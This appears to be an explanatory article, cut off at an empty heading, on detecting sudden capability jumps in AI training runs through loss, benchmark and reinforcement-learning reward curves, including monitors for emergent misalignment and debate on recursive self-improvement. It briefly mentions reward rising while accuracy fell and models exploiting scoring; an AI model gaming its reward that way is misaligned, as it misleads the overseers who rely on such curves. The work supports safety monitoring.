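# Detecting abrupt capability gains from learning curves during open-ended AI training

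## What learning curves record and what counts as an abrupt gain

A learning curve plots an AI model's performance against the amount of training it has had. Engineers use these curves to check whether a training run is going well and whether more training is worth the money. People who work on AI safety also use them to watch for sudden gains, because a model might quickly pick up a dangerous skill during a run that looks ordinary, and someone would need to notice early enough to act.

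### Steps, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of them. In each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, works out how far its outputs were from the right ones, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The measure of error is called the loss. Language models begin with pretraining, a long phase in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss in this phase is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. It usually falls steeply at first and then slowly for a very long time when plotted against training steps, data or computing power.

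Engineers also save copies of the model's parameters during training. They can test each copy, called a checkpoint, as they would a finished model. The test should be held out, meaning that the training data did not contain its questions; otherwise a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. Scores from successive checkpoints form a second learning curve. This curve has data only for the checkpoints that engineers tested, and the lines connecting those points are not measurements.

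The two curves can look quite different for the same run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, offers one explanation. A model may learn many separate skills, each rather abruptly, but at different times because some come up more often in the data than others. The total loss combines all these changes, so it falls smoothly, and only a very large change makes a visible bump. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing sudden happened.

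### How reinforcement learning changes the curve

In supervised training, every example comes with a right answer, so every step has some error to reduce. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The learning curve plots the average reward, which should rise. Because the model learns from its own attempts, what it can learn next depends on what it can already do.

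Developers now teach language models much of their mathematics and programming through RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one or runs its code against tests. The model attempts the same problem several times, each attempt passes or fails, and the update makes the passing attempts more likely. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four attempts fail or all four pass, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

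How often this happens depends on the pass rate *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both passes and failures:

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

The chance that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures is highest when the pass rate *p* is one half. With eight attempts, the chance is about 99% at that pass rate, about 8% at a pass rate of 1%, and zero at a pass rate of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several methods meant to help on a graph-search task that their model never solved. None of them got training started, but adding easier problems to the training set did.

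So a reward curve can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, because each early success makes further successes, and therefore further learning, more likely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such a climb on programming problems where fewer than 1% of attempts had passed all the tests. A steep rise in reward is partly a product of this learning rule, and it may also overstate how new the ability is. A model with a pass rate of 1% already has about a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 independent tries. Researchers call this probability pass@100, or pass@k for k tries.

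More reward does not always mean more ability. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed RL runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Held-out tests therefore matter at least as much in RL as in supervised training.

### Training without a fixed end

In open-ended training, new tasks or opponents appear as the learner improves, with no fixed task set or end point. The older example is self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, through AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go, to current language models. The other example is automatic task generation. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, a Challenger that writes tasks from documents and a Solver that looks up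 passages and answers them. They found that the Challenger had to keep learning too for its tasks to stay at the limit of what the Solver could do.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) formally defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if they become ever harder to predict for an observer who stopped learning at some point, and learnable if an observer who has seen more of the history predicts them better. A television that keeps changing channel is novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next one. Few current systems would fully meet this definition, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places them along a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

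A model's performance can level off even with an endless supply of tasks. *OpenSIR* (2025) reports this after extended training of a model that invents and solves its own mathematics problems. A reward curve can also stay flat during a large gain in skill. For example, when a game program plays an equal copy of itself, each wins about half the games, however strong both have become.

### A jump, an acceleration and a runaway

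"Sudden acceleration" can refer to three different events. The smallest is a jump, which is a large gain in one ability over a short part of a single training run. On a curve of test scores, a jump appears as a steep section between two flatter ones.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) records an abrupt gain in a language model with 1.9 billion parameters. Over the first trillion tokens of training, its scores on C-Eval and MMLU, multiple-choice exams in Chinese and English, hovered around 27 and 26, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to roughly 36 and 33, although the mixture of training data had not changed. The developers could not explain the rise. The case is valuable because it comes from an ordinary pretraining run, not an experiment built to produce jumps. But both exams share a format, so the model may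 have learned to handle multiple-choice questions rather than suddenly gained knowledge in dozens of subjects.

Two established terms, grokking and emergence, overlap with "abrupt gain". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines grokking as a model reaching near-perfect accuracy on its training data early and near-perfect accuracy on unseen data only much later, after a long plateau. RL researchers also use the word for a reward that stays near zero and then rises sharply. Emergence is the appearance of an ability that was absent or undetectable in smaller or earlier models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives multi-step arithmetic as an example. Researchers disagree about how many reported cases of emergence result from the choice of measure.

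An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, so the curve bends upward and keeps its new slope. This can happen within a run, but the case that has drawn most attention concerns successive models, where each point on the plot is a finished system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving them at about twice its earlier pace. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of it.

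In runaway improvement, each gain in ability speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The slope of the learning curve would keep rising, and in the strongest versions of the idea, each doubling of ability would take less time than the one before.

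The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but that phrase often has a narrower meaning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which Anthropic says has not happened yet. Such a system might still improve slowly if each advance were harder to find than the last, and AI development might speed up a good deal with people still involved. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is helping to build better AI but denies that a fast takeoff follows.

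A jump, an acceleration and a runaway all begin with a few points above the old trend. Later points distinguish them, because the curve flattens after a jump, holds its new slope after an acceleration, and keeps steepening in a runaway. But waiting for those points uses up the time to respond that a warning is meant to provide.

They also call for different monitors. To catch a jump, engineers need to test particular abilities on closely spaced checkpoints, and they may have only hours or days before the run has passed the steep part. An acceleration across models shows only on a scale that can compare many models fairly. It may leave months to respond, though several models may have to appear before anyone can be confident of it. To detect a runaway, someone has to measure how much AI contributes to AI research and whether that contribution grows with each model, because a bigger computing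 budget can also bend the curve upward. The time to respond would shrink as a runaway went on, so a delay of a few months would do more harm later in the process.

### Detecting a change and forecasting it

A detector raises an alarm during a change or just after it, while a forecast comes before the change. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event, and it is easy to overrate an alarm that has almost no lead time.

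In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and recorded when each became able to continue a repeated sequence by copying. One alarm rule used the training loss, and another used a precursor, a measurable internal change that regularly comes before the ability. Both predicted the order in which the models gained the ability equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the precursor alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, and the loss alarm only 50. Howe calls the loss rule "a nowcast, not a forecast". A strong correlation between the times of an alarm and an event is therefore a poor guide to how much warning the alarm gives.

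Alarms on larger models can have the same weakness. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor during further training that pushed models towards harmful behaviour. In the tests, 24 runs had both an alarm and a crossing of the danger threshold. The alarm came before the crossing in 4 of these runs, at the crossing in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead time was zero steps.

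A detector like that is still useful because it lets engineers stop the run, set aside the affected checkpoint and go back to an earlier one. But it doesn't let them prepare before the ability exists, for example by tightening security or getting the right tests ready. That requires a forecast, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out a flaw in most of the evidence for forecasts. Researchers nearly always knew which ability had appeared before they searched the saved checkpoints for an earlier sign of it. Howe did fix the rule in advance and test it on fresh runs, but only with small models and an ability whose precursor was already known.

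### Who needs the warning, and how early

The engineer in charge of a run needs to know within hours that something has changed, and can pause the run on fairly weak evidence. A safety team needs to know which ability has changed, early enough to test it properly. Company leaders or a government deciding whether the next model should go ahead need evidence about the pace of progress, probably months in advance, and a mistaken halt at that level is expensive.

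The question should therefore include the false-alarm rate from the start. This is the share of runs, or of single tests, in which the alarm sounds although the event never comes. Suppose a team tests 50 abilities at each of 100 checkpoints, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. A run in which nothing unusual happens will then produce about 50 false alarms, and people will soon stop looking at them. A stricter threshold reduces that number, but alarms for real events then come later or not at all.

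Some developers include early warnings in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy in which the developer promises "early warning evaluations" of how close a model is to a critical level of capability, and says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress speeds up. Even with a written threshold, it can be unclear when a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15.

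## Choosing a measure that neither hides nor invents a jump

During training, an average score over many skills can stay smooth while one of them changes completely. A strict pass-or-fail score can rise sharply even if the model is improving steadily, and since 2022 researchers have argued about how many reported jumps come from strict scoring alone.

### How an average hides a jump

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out how a large number of sudden gains could add up to a smooth curve. They suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, with nothing in between, and it learns the most useful ones first. Usefulness falls off as a power law: the *k*-th quantum on the list helps with a share of examples proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), where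 *α* is a positive constant. Each quantum that the model still lacks adds to the average loss in proportion to that share. Summing over the missing ones gives the loss of a model that has learned the first *n*:

*L*(*n*) ≈ *a* + *c* · *n*^−*α*

Here *a* is the loss that remains once the model has learned the whole list, and *c* is another constant. The curve is smooth, like the ones researchers find when they plot loss against model size or data, even though every step is a sudden gain. The gains also spread out in time. If the training needed for a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it comes up, a quantum half as common takes twice as long to learn.

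To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits held an odd or an even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law, with *α* set to 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly because most subtasks were too rare to affect it much. The most common subtask makes up about a third of all the examples, so learning it lowers the total considerably. The hundredth most common makes up about 0.05%, so going from pure guessing to a perfect score on it would lower the total loss by about 0.05% of its starting value, which is too little to notice among the ordinary noise of training.

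Michaud and colleagues found a messier pattern in real language when they measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of text for the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta at once, though this reading assumes the theory is right. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model predicts well how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps, which is the axis that matters during a run. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the quantisation model, using it to derive a formula for how model size and the supply of fresh text together limit the number of skills a model can learn.

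Even if the theory has gaps, total loss is a poor detector of sudden gains. A few do show up in the loss curve, which has a small bump, for example, when language models learn to copy repeated sequences.

Splitting the average loss into parts can reveal jumps that the average hides. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tracked the loss on each example, divided it further according to the directions in which the model's parameters had moved, and grouped the examples whose losses fell together. On the addition of three-digit numbers, grouping the plain loss curves separated the examples by digit position. The finer division also picked out the skill of carrying a digit. Nobody had to name carrying in advance, which is useful when no one may have thought to test for the worrying ability.

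Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where the slope of a curve changes most, which they find by comparing measurements from before and after. This method is harder to use on a live run because it requires later checkpoints, and because even a gently bending curve has a point where its slope changes most.

A simpler count is sometimes enough to reveal a jump. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and report a distinct shift from fragments to whole words in its vocabulary that did not stand out in its loss curves.

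Test scores are averages too. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* groups benchmark questions by difficulty and compares models of increasing scale. Scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out and the overall score stagnated, but it rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to improve again. Plotting the easy and hard questions separately would have shown that scores were changing while the overall score was flat.

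The choice of benchmark also affects which jumps are visible. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), models' behaviour swung back and forth during pretraining on one suite of tests, while scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. Anyone looking only at the common datasets would have missed the swings, and a single upswing on the other suite might have looked like a lasting gain. Checking the next few checkpoints before calling a rise a jump helps avoid that mistake. Splitting the curves also creates more chances for a false alarm.

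### How a strict score invents a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Correct tokens out of 10, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

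A model at the top of the table gets half the tokens right, but it has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 such questions and appearing to have no ability. Longer answers make the rise later and steeper. When answers are 100 tokens long, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.9 gets about three in 100,000 fully correct, and a model with an accuracy of 0.99 gets 37% fully correct.

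Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. The model usually scores one if it assigns the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise, so a tiny shift between two close options can change the score from zero to one. Zhao makes the general point that applying a pass mark to a smoothly changing quantity can produce a sudden change in the result. But a benchmark's average score jumps only if the model crosses the pass mark on many questions at about the same time. If the crossings are spread out, the average rises gradually.

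### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. Each point on their plots was a separate finished model, not a checkpoint from one run. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training took about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations, and then scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation before their scores rose.

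Another of their examples shows that it is risky to conclude from a flat curve that a model will never learn something. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in the usual one-example setting, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance by being much larger, without any major change in design.

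Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict scoring might explain the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200, they measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they couldn't use this to explain why the scores jumped or to predict the model size at which they would. They also pointed out that many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

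Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring was responsible for the jump. They rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer, and the jump turned into a steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, which makes that count stronger evidence than it would be if those were the only two measures used.

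This is good evidence that strict scoring can create the appearance of a jump, but weaker evidence that nothing sudden ever happens. The arithmetic tests covered only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a steep rise within that range would be hard to tell from a gentle one.

The most detailed reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were the MMLU and C-Eval exams and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, models of every size scored no better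 than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Extrapolating from the earlier points would have missed this climb, even though it was gradual.

Du and colleagues repeated the two exams with smoother measures. The probability the model gave to the correct option still stayed flat and then rose. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve before the threshold. But it can improve even when the probability of the correct option stays the same. Suppose a model gives the correct option 25% and one wrong option 75%. Its Brier score is 1.125, where lower is better. If it later spreads the 75% evenly over three wrong options, its score improves to 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in the LaMDA models, so some of that smoothness may have come from the models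 spreading probability more evenly over the wrong options.

Smaller experiments also suggest that abilities appear at a particular loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained models of several sizes to recall and continue number sequences. The larger models gained these abilities after fewer examples, but nearly all did so at about the same loss. Such a threshold could be useful in a training run because engineers already record the loss. However, they would have to find the value themselves, since the 2.2 threshold holds for one data mixture, one tokenizer and one model design. An ability that no model has yet shown has no known threshold.

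Whether a jump appears can also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in their seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned the method and one of models that had not. As size increased, the share of models that succeeded mostly grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might therefore see a jump or a smooth line, depending on the seeds.

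Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so strict scoring did not create the clusters. They found two groups again in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layers at random 80 times and training each copy further on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed to produce a valid answer. At 10%, the copies split into a group that still failed and a group that answered at chance level or better, and above 20% all of them managed it. The groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned the multiple-choice format. That fits the suspicion that the abrupt rise on MMLU and C-Eval in the Index model, described earlier, was a gain in format. A team can check this easily by plotting the share of valid answers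 next to the share of correct ones.

All of these runs were small or artificial, and luck may matter less in ordinary pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a comparison of several pretraining runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed a lot. It also concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because others also appear in continuous measures and inside single runs. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) cites work suggesting that even grokking often looks striking because of the measure, and looks much less striking when the loss is plotted.

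### When the whole answer has to be right

If the worry is that a model could write a program that breaks into a computer, the strict score measures what people care about, because a program with 99% of its tokens right may not run. A rise from 1% to 90% on that score is a real change in what the model can do, even if the probabilities of single tokens changed smoothly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the measure of interest is often all-or-nothing by nature.

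So Schaeffer and colleagues have not shown that such jumps are harmless. If they are right about a given task, someone could have predicted the jump, but only by plotting the smoother measure and knowing how it related to the strict one. That is demanding, because a smooth measure found only after the jump is no help in predicting it. The team would have to name the measure beforehand and say at what value the strict score will rise sharply.

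Average accuracy per token does not always predict accuracy on the whole answer. Suppose that in the ten-token example the model gets nine of the tokens right 99.9% of the time, but the tenth, which holds the hard step, only 1% of the time. Its average accuracy per token is 0.9, as in the middle row of the table, but it gets the whole answer right only 1% of the time instead of 35%. If the model then suddenly learns to get the hard step right 99% of the time, the strict score rises to 98%, while the average rises only from 0.9 to just under 1. The average hides a real jump that is visible in the strict score. A team therefore needs both kinds of curve, and the smooth one should track the worst step of the answer as well as the average.

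### Measures that show progress below the threshold

The measure that takes the least compute is the log-likelihood of a known correct answer, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. It requires no sampling, so engineers can compute it at every checkpoint. In the ten-token example it rises from −6.9 to −1.1 to −0.1, and most of that rise happens while the strict score is still low. It works best when there is only one right answer. A programming problem has many, and a model may become more likely to solve it while becoming less likely to write the reference solution. The calculation also gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so it doesn't show whether the model would recover from its own mistakes.

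Partial credit avoids some of this, because it scores what the model produces. A test can count correct digits, passed unit tests or completed stages of a longer task. But a model can collect the easy points and get no closer to finishing. Wei and colleagues noted that in multi-step problems the quality of the intermediate steps can also rise suddenly from chance, and in that case partial credit would give little warning either.

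A more active test is to fine-tune a copy of a checkpoint, training it briefly on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues did this with checkpoints of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, scores rose above chance at an earlier, weaker checkpoint than with ordinary prompting, and more fine-tuning examples moved that point earlier still. The shift was the same for models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss, so evenly spaced checkpoints from a single run are enough for the test.

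To turn this into a forecast, they describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls to some value *E*, and as a straight rise after that:

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*B* is the chance-level score and *A* is the steepness of the rise. They repeat the fine-tuning with different numbers of examples *D* and fit a curve to the way *E* moves:

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

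The constants *k*, *α* and *C* come from the fit, and this *α* is unrelated to the one in the quantisation model. Extending the fitted curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives an estimate of the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning. This step also answers the objection that fine-tuning may have taught the model the task instead of revealing an ability it was about to gain.

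On four standard benchmarks, the estimates came within 0.1 of the true loss, in some cases using models with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. For a monitor, this is the most promising result in the dispute because it forecasts future abilities instead of only measuring present ones better. But Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger models were already known to succeed. Loss also falls so slowly late in a run that an error of 0.1 could correspond to a long stretch of training. To test for a dangerous skill, a team would need a few hundred good examples of it, and the test would produce a copy of the model that is better at the skill, which the team would have to keep secure.

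The remaining approach is to let the model try many more times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* reports that small models with poor scores still improve consistently in ways that conventional tests miss. The number of attempts needed depends on the pass rate. If a model succeeds on 0.05% of attempts, or one in 2,000, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 6% with 128 attempts, 63% with 2,000, and 95% with 6,000. Even 128 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of about 2%, which is 40 times higher than in this example.

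It takes fewer attempts to find one success than to track changes in the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.05%, 6,000 attempts yield three successes on average. If the rate doubled, they would yield an average of six, but six or more also occur about 8% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. To be reasonably sure of a doubling at this level, a team would need tens of thousands of attempts at each checkpoint, so it makes sense to reserve heavy sampling for the few tasks that matter most.

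The attempts also need a very reliable checker. If the model succeeds in 0.05% of attempts, a checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000 would record about twice as many false successes as real ones, so someone has to read the few answers it accepts. Sampling also doesn't help much on four-option multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Results should stay separate for each problem, because an average pass rate of 0.05% over 2,000 problems could mean that the model occasionally solves any of them, or that it always solves one and never the rest.

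How much a rare success matters depends on who is using the model. Someone who can check each result and easily try again could already get a working answer from a model with a pass rate of 0.05%. But if a single failure would expose an attacker, the same model is of little use to them until its pass rate is far higher. The team has to decide which situation it is guarding against before it sets the pass rate that should raise an alarm.

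## Reading reward curves in reinforcement learning

Sudden gains can be seen in RL reward curves, but steepness alone is a poor way to find them. In some large runs, the score has followed an S-shaped curve so closely that researchers could predict the second half of the run from the first. In some smaller runs, the score has stayed near zero for hundreds of steps and then climbed to almost 100%. Both kinds of curve have a steep part, so a team needs to know how steep an ordinary run gets before it calls a climb abnormal.

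### The S-shaped curve of an ordinary run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor) on RL runs with language models, mostly on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and plotted the average pass rate against compute used. The training reward would have been harder to interpret, because their final recipe permanently drops a problem once the model passes at least 90% of its attempts, so the remaining problems are harder on average.

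The formula they fitted to these points is:

*R* = *R₀* + (*A* − *R₀*) / (1 + (*Cmid* / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the pass rate after the run has used compute *C*, and *R₀* is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as training continues. *Cmid* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the climb is.

Take a model that starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with *B* equal to 2 and *Cmid* equal to 1,000 GPU-hours.

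| Compute used (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.22 | |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 4,000 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

The same four constants produce every row, including the slowdown at the end. Someone watching the run might report an acceleration at 1,000 GPU-hours, because the gain from doubling compute is twice the previous gain, but this increase is part of the same curve. A pass rate well above the curve predicted from earlier points, such as 0.55 at 1,000 GPU-hours, would be evidence of a sudden gain.

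The team has to fix that prediction in advance, because the formula can also fit a jump if *B* is free to take any value. The climb from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes a ninefold increase in compute when *B* is 2, but only about a quarter more compute when *B* is 20, which makes the curve look like a step. In the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, *B* was about 1.7. A fitted *B* many times higher than in the team's earlier runs would therefore itself be a warning of an abrupt gain.

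That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit used the points up to 50,000 GPU-hours and gave a ceiling of 0.645. The later points lay close to the predicted curve. For a larger model, a fit to the points up to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the rest of the run, which ended at about 45,000. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining loss, instead predicted that the 8-billion-parameter model would eventually pass every attempt when fitted to the same points.

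An excess of 0.05 above the fitted curve that lasted for several tests would be hard to attribute to chance. Khatri and colleagues repeated one training recipe three times and adopted an error margin of 0.02 based on how much the fitted ceilings varied. The noise in a single test is smaller, since 16,000 attempts give a standard error of at most 0.004.

A rise above the expected reward curve could come from a change of settings partway through the run rather than a sudden discovery by the model. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Reward can also rise because the model learns to exploit the scoring. Drops below the curve often mean that training has become unstable. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers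 were exceeding the length limit.

The method also provides no baseline for the earliest points on the reward curve. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the reward at first rose quickly and almost in a straight line, and less stable recipes often stalled during that period. Including those hours made little difference to the fit for the largest run, but nobody could have known that at the time.

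### How far the fits extrapolate

Later studies have tested such fits on other models and tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Besides the S-shaped curve, they tried a log-linear formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the mixed run flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted.

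In the worked example, the pass rates at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours are 0.28, 0.40 and 0.52, a gain of 0.12 per doubling. A log-linear fit to those three points predicts 0.64 at 4,000 GPU-hours, while the S-shaped curve predicts 0.58. A team that had drawn only the S-shaped curve and then measured 0.64 would have reported a departure, even though the model had kept improving by the same amount per doubling. It is safer to draw both curves and treat any point between them as ordinary.

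In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Most of the RL runs ended long before the score levelled off, so they could not estimate the ceiling reliably and used the log-linear formula instead. The slope of the RL curve rose with the amount of pretraining data, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84. The pretraining loss predicted the pass rate after a given amount of RL compute even better. These relationships also held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but no one has shown that they hold for the largest models. A developer with good records could use such relationships to draw an expected curve before an RL run starts.

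All these predictions work best on the kind of task that the run trains. Cheng and colleagues found them reliable on mathematics benchmarks but brittle on coding and planning. Scores on single benchmarks were also less steady than the average across benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. This limit is a problem for safety teams, since a dangerous skill may well be one that nobody set out to train.

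The longest extrapolations come from game-playing agents. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) compared finished agents from many separate runs in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, counting a win for whichever of two agents scored higher on the same game level. The rating rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. A fit to the smaller runs was off by less than 50 Elo points at ten times the compute of the largest run it included. At a hundred times, it was about 80 points too high, an error of 11 percentage points in the predicted win rate.

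When Zheng and colleagues fitted the average game score instead of the Elo rating, the predictions were much worse, and in Craftax the formula did not even fit the smaller runs. Game designers choose how many points each achievement earns, so the score can rise unevenly while skill improves steadily. An Elo rating avoids this, but it only ranks an agent against the others and doesn't show what the agent can do. Each point in these fits was a finished run, so they also don't directly test whether a jump would stand out within a single run.

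Ordinary reward curves are much harder to predict than the best published examples. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs, including 150 RL runs from more than twenty sources, and gave forecasting methods the first 20% of each. The best curve-fitting method in their main comparison had only 13% less error on the RL curves than a forecast that repeated the last observed value, compared with 62% less on loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning. The best language model reduced the error on the RL curves by 43%, and about a third of its advantage over curve fitting came from reading the experiment's description and code.

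Khatri and colleagues had advantages over those forecasters. They averaged thousands of attempts for each point, used half of the run instead of a fifth, and had picked a stable recipe after many trials. Without these advantages, a team may be well into a run before its prediction is reliable enough to compare new points with.

### A plateau followed by a jump

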